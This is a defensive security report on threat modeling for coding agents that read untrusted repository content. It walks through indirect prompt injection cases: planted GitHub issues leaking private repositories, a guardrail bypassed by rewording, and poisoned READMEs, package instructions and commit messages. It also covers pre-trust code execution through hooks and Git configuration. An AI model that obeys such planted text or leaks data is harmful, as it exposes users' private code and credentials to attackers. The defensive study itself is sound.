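# Threat modeling for coding agents that read untrusted repository content

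## How a coding agent works and where its trust boundary lies

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools for reading and editing code, running commands and calling online services. A developer describes a task in plain language, such as fixing a bug a customer reported, and the agent opens files, changes them, runs the tests and tries again until it has a result to hand back. Well-known examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google. These programs usually act with the authority of the person who started them. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, notes that many developers turn off confirmation prompts, so the agent installs packages, runs commands and pushes code with very little oversight.

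Much of what a coding agent reads comes from people its user has never met. Open software projects accept bug reports and proposed changes from anyone, and they depend on packages that strangers maintain. A developer who finds an odd demand in a bug report will ignore it, but a language model may carry it out with the developer's access. Threat modeling is the established way to think through such dangers before deploying a system. Engineers describe the system, ask how someone could abuse it, and decide what to change.

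### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop that OpenAI's Codex runs. A program around the model, called the harness, combines the user's request and some standing instructions into one text, the prompt. The model receives the prompt as a sequence of tokens, integers that each stand for a fragment of text, and generates more tokens in reply. The reply is either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for the harness to run a particular command or fetch a particular file. The harness carries out any tool call, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a message with no tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

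The model produces text, and ordinary software acts on that text. The model itself never accesses the disk or the network. For security, this is the most useful fact about the design, because the software can block an action before carrying it out.

The model also keeps no memory between calls. Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that the harness has to replay the whole conversation each time. Codex makes every new prompt begin with an exact copy of the previous one so that the provider can reuse earlier computation. If the agent reads a hostile paragraph at its third step, the paragraph is therefore still in the input at the fortieth, unless Codex has condensed the conversation because it grew too long. Even then, the summary may preserve the paragraph's effect.

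Messages in a Codex prompt have roles, which rank from system through developer and user down to assistant. Unlike an operating system permission, a role only indicates how much weight the content should have, and whether the model gives it that weight depends on how well training has worked. Codex records tool output as a separate type of entry, while in Willison's simplified illustration the harness returns it under the user's label. In both cases, a stranger's bug report becomes part of the same input sequence as the user's request to fix the bug.

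### Prompt injection

Prompt injection exploits that shared sequence. An attacker writes text that the model reads as material for its task and then follows as an instruction. The attacker does not need to contact the agent, only to leave the text somewhere the agent will eventually read. Security engineers call this indirect prompt injection, and it is the form that matters for repositories.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", distinguishes it from jailbreaking, where a user tries to talk a model into producing something its maker forbids. In prompt injection, the user is normally the victim. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection because they see an embarrassing answer as the vendor's problem.

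He named the attack after SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and a careless site runs them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison is now harmful because SQL injection has a cure. With a parameterised query, the programmer supplies the command and the visitor's input separately, so the database engine can never interpret the input as a command. A language model can't enforce such a separation, because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Developers can train models to favour instructions from the right source, mark retrieved text as data, or run a detector over it. David C endorses some of these measures as ways to make attacks harder, but thinks there is a good chance that no such measure will ever be a cure.

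That argument rests on how models work and doesn't establish how large the remaining risk is. The likelihood of a failure in any one session may well be falling. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that training and safeguards have steadily lowered it, but that the damage one failure could do keeps growing as agents receive more access. Attackers are improving too. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the confidence tricks that work on people. A filter that looks for crude commands will miss a malicious bug report that reads like a reasonable request from a colleague.

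### The confused deputy

Security engineers encountered a similar problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler on a commercial timesharing system at a company named Tymshare. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to a system directory, because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions, so the company lost its billing information.

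Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own permission and its user's, with no way to express which one it meant to use for a given write. He points out that the code that wrote the output was correct until somebody granted the extra permission. Agents have almost the same problem. An agent that can only summarise bug reports for one person is fairly harmless. If the same agent, with its code unchanged, is given a credential for the company's private code, it becomes a deputy that any author of a bug report can try to confuse.

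Hardy's remedy carries over less well to coding agents. He proposed capabilities, objects that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The compiler would write debugging output with a capability from the user, and statistics with one of its own. This works because the compiler's programmer knows whom each write serves. When a model proposes a tool call after reading a request, forty files and a stranger's comment, nobody can reliably tell which of them the call serves. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to rely more on deterministic limits on what the system can do than on keeping hostile text away from the model. He also passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing.

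### Some GitHub terms

GitHub hosts software projects. A repository holds one project's files and their history, and a company usually groups its repositories under an organisation. Anyone can read a public repository, and anyone with an account can normally open an issue (a discussion thread for a bug report or request) in it. Only people the owner admits can see a private repository.

Outsiders who want to change a project's code make a fork, a copy under their own account that they can edit. They then open a pull request, which proposes adding their edits to the original project and lets others review and comment on them. Merging the pull request accepts the edits into the project.

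Programs identify themselves to GitHub with an access token, a secret string that stands in for a password and carries certain permissions over certain repositories. GitHub's automation system, GitHub Actions, runs workflows, each a series of steps that starts when something happens in a repository, such as when someone opens an issue. A company can put a coding agent inside a workflow, and the agent then starts and finishes with nobody watching.

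### Threat models and trust boundaries

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* reduces the practice to four questions: what the system is, what could go wrong with it, what to do about that, and whether the result is good enough. The resulting description is a threat model, and it needs to be specific. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends stating, for each threat, who the attacker is, what conditions the attack requires, what the attacker does, and the consequences for users and for assets, meaning anything of value that the system has to protect.

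A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parties with different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a company's own network. Designers look for these points because data that crosses one may need checking or blocking. In *Why do we call them trust boundaries?*, Shostack describes a narrower Microsoft term, "security boundary", which the engineer Mark Russinovich defines as a trust boundary that code and data cannot pass unless a security policy authorises it. Shostack dislikes the distinction and would rather companies either commit to defending the boundaries they draw or publicly abandon them.

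A coding agent's prompt contains a trust boundary between the user's request and the text of a GitHub issue, but no policy enforces it. The first boundary that software can enforce is at the harness, which receives each proposed tool call and can run or refuse it. The operating system, the network and GitHub then each accept or reject what the harness attempts. A diagram that separates the company's agent from a stranger's issue correctly shows who wrote what, but it exaggerates the protection, because once the agent has read the issue, its output is untrusted too.

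The rest of this report therefore assumes that at some point the model will follow an attacker's text. Engineers in other areas of security make a similar assumption, which they call "assume breach". GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a system for running agents inside workflows. The engineers who built it assume that an agent will try to read and write things it should not, communicate over unintended channels, and misuse the channels it legitimately has. David C measures the damage by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

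Most sessions will go fine, but assuming that a trick has worked lets an engineer use the agent's list of permissions to determine what it could do next. Nobody can know in advance whether a model will recognize a trick that hasn't been written yet.

### The running example

Suppose a company has two repositories in one GitHub organisation. The public one holds a library that customers use, and anyone can file issues on it. The private one holds the company's product. A maintainer of the library asks a coding agent to go through the open issues and fix the reported bugs.

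Invariant Labs attacked a very similar setup in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). They connected Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model, to a GitHub account through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of attaching tools to models. They then planted a malicious issue in a public demonstration repository and asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the owner's private repositories and put what it found, including a salary, into a public pull request. Every component worked as designed, but the boundary inside the prompt failed. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching its server. Among other remedies, they proposed confining an agent to a single repository per session.

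Levi's *GitLost*, a July 2026 report from Noma Security, demonstrates the same kind of leak inside a single organisation, using the product whose threat model GitHub had published four months earlier. The workflow ran when someone assigned an issue, and it could read the organisation's other repositories and post comments. An outsider's issue, disguised as a sales executive's note after a customer meeting, led the agent to copy a file from a private repository into a public comment. Levi got past GitHub's guardrails against this by rewording the request.

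Both firms sell protection for AI systems and both attacked repositories set up for the purpose, so the two cases show that the path exists but not how often real attackers take it. Some attackers are certainly trying, since Microsoft (2026) observed injection attempts in public repositories that use AI tools from several vendors, including text inside an HTML comment, which a browser does not display but the model still reads.

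For the company's agent, running on the maintainer's own machine with the usual permissions, the inventory looks like this:

- It reads the title, body and comments of each issue, the files in the public repository, test output and error messages, the documentation of packages the library uses, and any web page it looks up. Its token also lets it read the private repository.
- It holds an access token that covers both repositories, plus whatever else is lying about on the machine: login keys, cloud credentials, passwords in configuration files. Its conversation may by now contain private code as well.
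- It can run commands, edit any file the maintainer can edit, install packages, send requests over the internet, push code, open pull requests and post comments.

An agent running in a workflow has access to whatever secrets the workflow uses instead of the maintainer's personal files. GitHub's engineers warn that everything in such a workflow shares one trust domain by default, so the agent can get credentials intended for other steps.

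If the text of one issue takes control of the agent, the agent can copy the private repository into a public comment, because it has what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. It can also alter a build script so that the harm happens later on somebody else's computer, or flood the maintainers with junk pull requests. The company can recover from some of these outcomes more fully than from others. UT Austin's teaching slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* note that recovery tools can restore files but cannot undo a disclosure. An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with its access if it were fully hijacked. OWASP's contributors equate an unrestricted agent's blast radius with that of a compromised developer workstation.

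After writing the inventory, the company decides which combinations of access are dangerous and lists every place in its repositories where an attacker can write. It then sets controls, roughly in the order an attack would meet them: who may start the agent, where it runs and what it can reach, which channels could carry data out, which commands need a person's approval, and who approves pushes and merges. Next, it makes deeper changes to the design by separating the part that reads strangers' text from the part that writes, and by tracking where each piece of information came from. If the risk is still too high, the company has to give up a capability. Finally, it tests the whole design against attackers who adapt to the defences and compares its choices with those that have worked elsewhere.

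## Deciding which combinations of access are dangerous

The company's agent has a good reason for most of its permissions. It has to read issues to learn what the bugs are and push code to fix them. A reviewer who considers each permission separately will approve nearly all of them and miss the danger, which comes from one agent holding several together. Willison, Meta and OpenAI have each published a way to recognise dangerous combinations. All three methods would flag the company's agent as it stands, but they differ on what to do with it and on some versions with fewer permissions that look safe.

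### Theft

The easiest test to apply is Willison's lethal trifecta, the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. He defines each part broadly. Untrusted content is any text or image that an attacker could get in front of the model. A tool that reads email supplies it, because anyone can send an email. Any tool that can make a web request is a way to send data out. Loading an image or showing the user a link to click also counts, because the address can carry the stolen text. An agent with all three is vulnerable to data theft, and removing any one of them prevents it.

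By June 2025, when Willison published the test, researchers had found thefts of this kind in more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the way data got out. Those fixes don't help a developer who uses MCP to connect an issue reader, a file tool and an email tool from different suppliers, because no one supplier is responsible for the combination. Willison advises such users to avoid the combination altogether. He distrusts products that claim to detect attacks, because an attacker can look for the 5% that get past a filter that stops 95%. In later posts tagged "lethal-trifecta", he writes that the ability to send data out is usually the easiest part to remove, since the agent stays useful without it.

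Willison's trifecta covers only data theft. A hijacked agent could delete a branch or add a vulnerability to a release without reading anything private, and the test would not flag it.

### Damaging changes

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the test to cover that kind of harm. It lists three properties an agent can have: (A) it processes untrustworthy inputs, (B) it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and (C) it can change state or communicate externally. Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file, a database record or a branch. An agent should have at most two of these properties within one session, which lasts until the agent starts again with a fresh context window. If a task needs all three in one session, the agent must not run on its own, and a person or some other reliable check has to validate what it does.

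Meta's main example is an assistant that manages an inbox. A spam email tells it to collect the user's private messages and forward them to the attacker. Meta describes three designs that would stop this:

- The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, so the spam never reaches it (BC).
- It runs in a test environment with no real data (AC).
- It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft (AB).

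Meta also imagines an internal coding agent that works on production systems at high speed with few interruptions. The design keeps B and C and gives up A by filtering everything the agent reads according to who wrote it. This is sensible for a codebase that only employees touch. The company with the public library can't do the same, because its agent's task requires reading customers' bug reports, which are untrusted input.

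Meta first published the rule with a diagram of three overlapping circles, titled "Choose Two", which labelled each overlap between two circles "safe". Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the rule because it covers damage that his trifecta leaves out. But he objected to calling the overlap of A (reading untrusted text) and C (changing things) safe, because an agent with both can do harm without access to private data. He also recognized that an exception for this pair would spoil the simplicity that made the rule attractive.

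Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers access to any sensitive system, whether or not it is private. An agent without B can write and communicate freely, but only with systems that don't matter to its user's security, as in a tight sandbox. Meta then changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

With this reply the rule still holds, but it is harder to apply. On Ayzenberg's reading, a public library that customers install is a sensitive system even though anyone can read its code. An agent that can push to the library therefore has B as well as C, and so does any agent that can change something important. A designer has to work out what each write could affect, and can't just check the agent's tools against the diagram. If the agent reads strangers' text, the designer can either keep it away from anything important or let it read important things without changing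 or sending anything.

Judging each session separately can miss hostile instructions that persist between sessions. Many agents keep notes, and a hostile instruction saved there can return in a later session that reads no issues and appears to have only B and C. A security blogger who annotated Meta's post, under the same title, *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), wondered whether "change state" includes the agent's internal state. The blogger guessed that it doesn't, but thought it would need to for agents with a persistent scratch pad. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026), which restates the trifecta, does count writing to persistent memory under the third leg, along with modifying databases. "Lethal trifecta" may therefore mean Willison's narrow version or this wider one, so it's worth checking which is meant.

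Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't address spam, excessive privileges, an agent's own mistakes, or lesser results of prompt injection such as a misleading answer. An agent's mistakes can be serious. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reported that the leak affected more than 300 organisations and included billing records. An agent that reads only trusted text could cause a similar leak, since it needs only private files and somewhere public to put them. Meta also warns that a design that satisfies the rule can still fail if the user approves a warning without reading it, and concedes that the rule works badly for background tasks, where stopping to ask a person is disruptive or ineffective.

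The rule is also provisional. Meta offers it only "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection", and there is now some evidence that this is getting closer. In August 2026 Anthropic published an evaluation it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 720 attacks, drawn from 72 scenarios, against Claude Code in auto mode, where a model allows or blocks each action in place of a person. None succeeded against the three Claude models tested. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote that the company should have called its post "defeating the lethal trifecta".

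Willison would like to believe it, but he wants more independent confirmation. He doesn't see any version of auto mode catching an attack in which a package's instructions tell the agent to fetch test files using a second, malicious package. No successes in 720 attempts is good evidence about attacks resembling those 72 scenarios, but much weaker evidence about attacks that look like ordinary project setup, and attackers can choose either kind.

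### Checking the dangerous action

OpenAI starts from the action instead of the list of capabilities. Its 2026 post borrows source-and-sink analysis, which security engineers already use on ordinary programs to check whether a visitor's input can reach a function that runs commands. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In an agent, the source is often untrusted content, and the sink might be sending information to a third party, following a link or using a tool. UT Austin's slides apply these terms to coding agents, with sources such as pull requests, web pages, dependencies and out-of-date files, and sinks such as the shell, the network, GitHub and cloud services. The slides also allow for sources that mislead the agent by accident, which neither Willison's test nor Meta's covers.

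OpenAI tries to limit the damage a deceived agent can do without asking the designer to give up a capability. It compares the agent to a customer service employee who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie successfully, so software caps the amount any employee can give away. ChatGPT has a comparable control called Safe Url, which is meant to detect when information from the conversation is about to go to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail earlier because the model refuses, but it also reproduces an attack from 2025 that worked half the time in testing.

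| | Harm that counts | What the designer judges | When a task needs all three capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willison | Theft of private data | The agent with all its tools | Remove a leg |
| Meta | Theft, and damage to any system that matters | One session | Have a person or another reliable check supervise |
| OpenAI | Any dangerous action or disclosure | Each route from a source to a sink | Ask the user at the sink, or block the action |

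Willison and OpenAI differ mainly over how far to trust a check at the sink. A check that always detects private data leaving would let the agent keep all three legs, but if an attacker can disguise the data or find a route that the check doesn't cover, only removing a leg helps. OpenAI offers both approaches. In June 2026 it began rolling out Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outbound network requests. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, said that users lose some functionality with it on and that it is meant for people at elevated risk. Willison praised the setting because it uses fixed rules that no model evaluates. He also inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker.

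### Paths through the agent

All three frameworks are based on reachability. An exploit needs a path from something an attacker can write, through the agent, to a harmful action, and the agent needs the authority to take that action. Data theft also requires the agent to have read something private. Meta describes the path as running from A to B to C, but the private data can come first. An agent that read a private repository an hour ago and now opens a hostile issue is just as exposed, because the private material is usually still in its prompt.

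In an ordinary program the code fixes which paths exist. In an agent, the model can pass any tool's output to any other tool, so a set of harmless tools can form a path that nobody designed. Take three tools that the company might review separately:

- The issue reader returns public text, so it can't disclose anything.
- The file reader shows a maintainer only the files that the maintainer could open anyway.
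- The comment tool publishes only the text that its caller supplies.

Reading issues, reading private files, and posting comments each pass review when considered separately. If an agent can do all three in one session, a stranger can open an issue that instructs it to copy a private file into a comment. Every permission check succeeds because the agent uses the permissions of a maintainer, who is allowed to read the file and post comments.

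Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this permission laundering in *ChainCaps*. In their opening example, which involves no attacker, an agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the summary to a distribution list. Each call is authorised, but the salaries have left the company's control. They ran 56 adversarial tasks on five models, counting an attack as successful if restricted data reached, or was used to authorise, an action that the data's source didn't permit. With only per-tool permissions, between 25% and 68% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

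Tools that could form part of such a path are easy to find. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 public MCP servers, looking for ones that could bring in hostile text, collect private data or send it out. They judged 1,062 tools (8.7%) and 370 servers (27.2%) usable in an attack. An attack also needs a user who has installed tools that fill all three roles, and the census doesn't show how many users have. Wu and colleagues, in *ChainFuzzer* (2026), searched complete agent applications instead. Their program looks for tools in which the caller's input can influence a dangerous operation, such as running a command, and then works backward to the other tools that could supply that input. Jiang and colleagues report that it found 365 multi-tool vulnerabilities in 19 of 20 applications.

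Invariant Labs (2025) built a scanner on the same idea and called such a path a toxic flow. The scanner draws a graph of possible sequences of tool calls. It labels each tool by how trustworthy its output is, how sensitive its data is and whether it could send data out, then scores the dangerous sequences. Invariant Labs argues that a proper analysis has to consider every combination of tools, and that number grows quickly. GitHub (2025) counted 27 tools in just two of its MCP server's tool groups, which makes about 134 million combinations.

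A team assessing its own agent can check the full set of tools instead of every combination. Adding a tool never closes an attack path, so if any combination is dangerous, the full set is too. The team only needs to ask whether each tool can return strangers' text, return private data, or send or change something important. If the full set can do all three, an attacker has a path to steal data unless a rule outside the model blocks it. If the agent can read strangers' text and change something important, an attacker has a path to cause damage even if the agent has no access to private data. The team needs to compare combinations only when deciding what to remove.

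### The GitHub MCP exploit

In Invariant Labs' attack of May 2025, the dangerous combination of access existed within a single product. A planted issue led an agent to publish its user's private data in a pull request, including the user's salary, the names of private projects and a plan to move to South America. Unlike earlier attacks, this one needed no malicious MCP server. Invariant Labs named the pattern a toxic agent flow.

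Willison sees the case as a complete trifecta in one installation, because GitHub's server could read issues written by anyone, read private repositories and open public pull requests. His advice against mixing tools from different sources wouldn't have warned this user, who had connected a single official server. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes the theft as a file reader chained to a network tool. That description is misleading for anyone using the catalogue as a checklist, because the data left through a pull request, an ordinary GitHub function that a reviewer might not count as a network tool.

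Under Meta's Rule of Two, the session needed supervision because it had all three properties. It would have had some by default, since Claude Desktop, which Invariant Labs used, asks the user to confirm each tool call unless the user turns this off. Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. With the default settings, the session would have complied with the rule, but keeping the salary private would still have depended on the user reading a proposed pull request closely after a run of routine confirmations.

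In OpenAI's terms, the source was the issue and the sink was the creation of a public pull request, using a token that covered both private and public repositories. A check at the sink would have shown the user the text about to become public and asked for approval. A tired user is more likely to answer that one question properly than the tenth question about reading a file.

Invariant Labs' limit of one repository per session breaks the attack path at a different point. Software outside the model enforces the limit, so a session that can open a pull request in the public repository cannot read private data from another repository. The hostile issue can still steer the agent into damaging the public repository.

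### What GitHub has changed since

In August 2025, GitHub began scanning what agents send to public repositories through its hosted MCP server. By default, it blocks any call that contains a secret such as an access token. GitHub warned that the scan won't stop leaks of other data, so the scan would probably have let the salary and the moving plans through.

In September 2025 GitHub introduced short-lived credentials that can replace personal access tokens. These limit how long a stolen credential works, but not what a hijacked agent can do during its session. Since January 2026 GitHub has also filtered the server's tools by the permissions of the user's token. This gives the agent fewer tools to misuse, though GitHub should already refuse calls that the token doesn't permit.

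The December 2025 changes made the server remove hidden text from issues and pull requests by default, including invisible characters and parts of code blocks that a browser doesn't display. This helps against text that a maintainer would never see, but not against a visible request in plain English, which is all that Levi needed for the *GitLost* attack on GitHub's Agentic Workflows in July 2026.

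GitHub added lockdown mode at the same time. When it is on, the server blocks the agent from reading public issues and pull requests whose authors lack push access, and it removes comments by anyone without that access. Lockdown mode would have stopped Invariant Labs' attack, since the agent would never have seen the issue. GitHub documents the same filter for Agentic Workflows.

A filter like this depends on accurate information about who has push access. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* (June 2026) described a flaw in versions 0.22.0 to 1.1.1 of the server. When several people shared one copy over the web, lockdown mode checked everyone's permissions with the credentials of the first user to connect. The results could be wrong, and Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529* notes that an error could let an outsider's text reach the model as trusted. If the first user's credentials expired, the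 check failed for everyone until someone restarted the server.

Users still have to switch on lockdown mode and read-only mode, according to the documentation for version 1.4.0 (GitHub, 2026). The default tools can read and write repositories, issues and pull requests, so a default installation with a token that reaches private repositories still has the lethal trifecta. GitHub has also started to label tool results as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, but according to the documentation on pkg.go.dev, a separate service handles enforcement.

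### The company's agent

For the company, it's easiest to begin with the sinks, because there are fewer of them than places where a stranger can write.

- **Posting on the public repository.** This is the route by which private code or credentials could leak into a comment, and all three frameworks flag it.
- **Pushing to the public library.** This path needs no private data, so the trifecta misses it. The Rule of Two catches it only if the company counts the library as a sensitive system. It should, because a flaw in the library ends up on customers' machines.
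- **Running commands on the maintainer's machine.** A command can do almost anything the maintainer can, including sending a web request. A control that watches only the agent's GitHub tools would miss data leaving this way.
- **Opening junk pull requests.** The path exists but the harm is small, and Meta puts spam outside its rule. The company might reasonably accept this one.

Lockdown mode and Meta's design for internal coding agents would remove the source from all four paths, but they would also remove every customer bug report. The company therefore has to keep the agent's access to untrusted content and restrict its other access.

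Narrowing the agent's token to the public repository puts the private code out of reach through GitHub. But the maintainer's login keys and cloud credentials are still on the machine, along with any local copy of the private code, so all three parts of the trifecta remain. Moving the agent to an empty machine removes those credentials and copies, leaving the token as the only secret. An attacker who obtains the token can push directly to the library for as long as it stays valid.

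At this point the agent can reach almost no private data, so it looks nearly safe by Willison's test. By Meta's test it still has all three properties, because it reads strangers' text and can change an important library. Meta's test is the better guide here. The company using the agent can let it prepare a fix unsupervised, but a person has to approve the fix before it reaches the library. That person should review the patch as if whoever filed the issue had written it.

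## Listing what an attacker can write in a repository

Besides its list of harmful actions, the company needs a list of the places where an attacker can put material. Issues are the most visible, but the agent also reads source code, documentation, commit history and test output, and the harness reads settings files that the model may never see. Some of this material can only mislead the model, but the rest can run as a program whether or not the model reads it, so it needs a different defence.

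### Three questions for every item

The inventory has a row for each item that the agent or its harness reads. For each one, the company records who can write it, when the agent or harness reads it, and whether they treat it as text or execute it.

For each location in a repository, the list should first name the least trusted person who could have written there, who is often not the usual author. Maintainers write most files on the main branch, but outsiders whose contributions they merged have also written there, and anyone who steals a maintainer's account could too. The least trusted writer also depends on the branch. When the agent checks out an outsider's pull request to test it, that outsider could have altered any file in the folder, including files that only maintainers normally touch.

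When a file takes effect matters because most safeguards start late. Many agents ask users who open a new folder whether they trust its contents. A file can take effect before the user answers, between the answer and the first request, during the task, or in a later session. For example, Anthropic warns that text planted in the instruction file CLAUDE.md loads again each time the agent starts.

The third answer determines what kind of fix is possible. If the model reads a hostile sentence, nothing can reliably stop it from following the sentence. If the harness runs a command because a repository file named it, a programmer can make the harness ignore the file until somebody approves it. Many items belong in both categories, such as a test file, which the agent can read as text and also run as a program.

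Documentation is not a reliable source for the last two answers. In *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, Nizry logged the files that Claude Code opened and the commands it ran before the trust prompt appeared, and found two ways for a repository to run code in that time. A company can log its own agent the same way, using a throwaway copy of the repository on a machine with no credentials.

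### Text that persuades the model

Anyone with a GitHub account can usually write an issue, a pull request title or a comment. AuthorityGate recounts that in April 2026, Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University used pull request titles and issue comments to hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot agent. All three agents ran system commands and leaked the credentials they held.

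A maintainer has to accept files into the repository but can miss a hostile README, because reviewers look for bad code and the README contains only sentences. Anthropic notes that a GitHub connector can pass every malware check and still load a poisoned README into the prompt. In a 2026 demonstration named Friendly Fire, the AI Now Institute used documentation and added files in a library under review to make Claude Code and Codex run an attacker's program. The attack involved no configuration files.

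Sometimes the attacker is a package's maintainer. The AI Now Institute also cites jqwik, a Java testing tool whose maintainer added an instruction telling agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but other agents did not. A company that depends on a package therefore has to list the package's maintainers among the people who can write what its agent reads.

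Agent instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md, should have their own row. Anyone can propose changes to these text files, but the harness puts them into the prompt as standing guidance, so the model is likely to give them more weight than a README. The company should review changes to them as carefully as changes to the build script.

Commit messages are easy to leave off this list. An agent trying to find out when a bug first appeared will search the project's history, which includes messages by every contributor whose commits the maintainers kept. Deleting a hostile file later doesn't remove the message of the commit that added it.

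Test output and error messages have the least obvious authors. The text may come from a package, a sample file attached to a bug report, or a server that the test contacted. An agent treats an error as a problem to solve, so a fix suggested in the error message looks like part of its task. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes a demonstration in which an agent troubleshooting an error ran a setup step from the project's documentation. That step gave the attacker access under the developer's account.

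A branch name can be dangerous both as text the model reads and as a string that the software around the model pastes into a command. LucidShark's *When a Git Branch Name Becomes a Weapon* reports that the security company BeyondTrust found OpenAI's Codex pasting branch names into a command. An attacker could use a specially named branch to steal the GitHub token of anyone who used Codex on it. OpenAI patched the flaw on 5 February 2026. Programmers can fully prevent this kind of flaw, as they can SQL injection, by passing the name to the command as plain data.

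### Code that runs before the user agrees

The trust prompt is supposed to keep code in a folder from running until the user agrees to trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that ran in Claude Code before the user had agreed. In the simplest case, a developer cloned a repository to review a pull request, and the repository included a project settings file that defined a hook, a command that the harness runs automatically at a set point in a session. Claude Code read the settings at startup and ran the hook before displaying the prompt. The model was not involved, so training it against prompt injection would not have helped.

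Anthropic fixed all three by waiting for the user's answer before reading or running any project configuration. It advises other developers to treat opening a project like an incoming request from the internet.

Nizry, who works at the code-analysis company Sonar, found that Claude Code used the version-control program Git to check the state of the repository before showing the prompt. Git keeps a local configuration file for each repository, and some of the settings in it name a program for Git to run. Claude Code 2.0.34 removed the check that Nizry had first exploited, but version 2.0.50 still ran five other Git commands before the prompt, and he found a setting that made one of them run an attacker's program. Anthropic had fixed these vulnerabilities by version 2.0.71, in December 2025.

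A repository could also bypass the folder trust prompt in Claude Code versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83, according to *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Claude Code checked a file inside the repository to decide whether the user already trusted the folder. An attacker could make that file point to another folder the user had trusted, so the prompt never appeared. Version 2.1.84 fixed this. Cursor's command-line agent had a comparable flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*. A cloned repository could run commands before the trust prompt, and outside the sandbox even when the user had turned the sandbox on. Cursor shipped a fix three days after the report, then closed the report as having no security impact.

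### GitSpawn

On 1 September 2026 Manifold Security, the firm that had reported the Cursor flaw, published eight flaws in seven command-line agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, goose, Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build) under the name GitSpawn. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) explains that in each case the agent runs a command set in the repository's Git configuration. The command runs with the user's full authority, outside the sandbox and without an approval prompt.

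Most of the flaws involve the same performance setting, which names a program to help Git find changed files. Agents run Git in the background at startup to check the current branch and what has changed, and Git then runs whatever program the setting names. This happened before the user accepted the trust prompt in Claude Code and Hermes Agent, and before the user logged in to Qwen Code.

An ordinary clone is safe from this attack, because Git doesn't copy the source's local configuration. The victim has to receive the repository folder with that configuration included, for example in a zip archive, on a shared drive or on a USB stick. That limits the danger for most developers, but a company that fixes customers' bugs is more exposed, because customers often attach a zipped sample project to show what went wrong.

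By 1 September, goose (version 1.44.0), Codex's command-line program (0.131.0) and Cursor had fixes, and Anthropic had closed the main path in Claude Code by version 2.1.196. Manifold's attacks still worked that day when it retested them on Qwen Code, Grok Build and Hermes Agent, and on Claude Code by a second path. Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026), published on 28 September, recommended Claude Code 2.1.265 or later but described one path in it as still unresolved.

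Manifold found that the startup behaviour Nizry had reported in Claude Code had returned in version 2.1.193, released in June 2026. paddo (2026), in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, blames the kind of fix Anthropic chose. When Microsoft's VS Code editor had this problem in 2021, Microsoft stopped it from running Git at all until the user trusted the folder. According to paddo, Anthropic instead removes the dangerous settings each time Claude Code calls Git, so the removal has to be added to every new feature that calls Git. The second path ran through a cloud review command that Anthropic added after Nizry's reports.

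paddo infers this from Manifold's wording, since Anthropic's release notes don't describe the fix, but the argument is good even if the inference turns out to be wrong. Blocking Git until the user agrees requires one correct check. Filtering requires a complete list of dangerous settings and a programmer who applies it everywhere. paddo also tested the main path on version 2.1.259 and found it closed, at least when Claude Code ran without its interactive screen.

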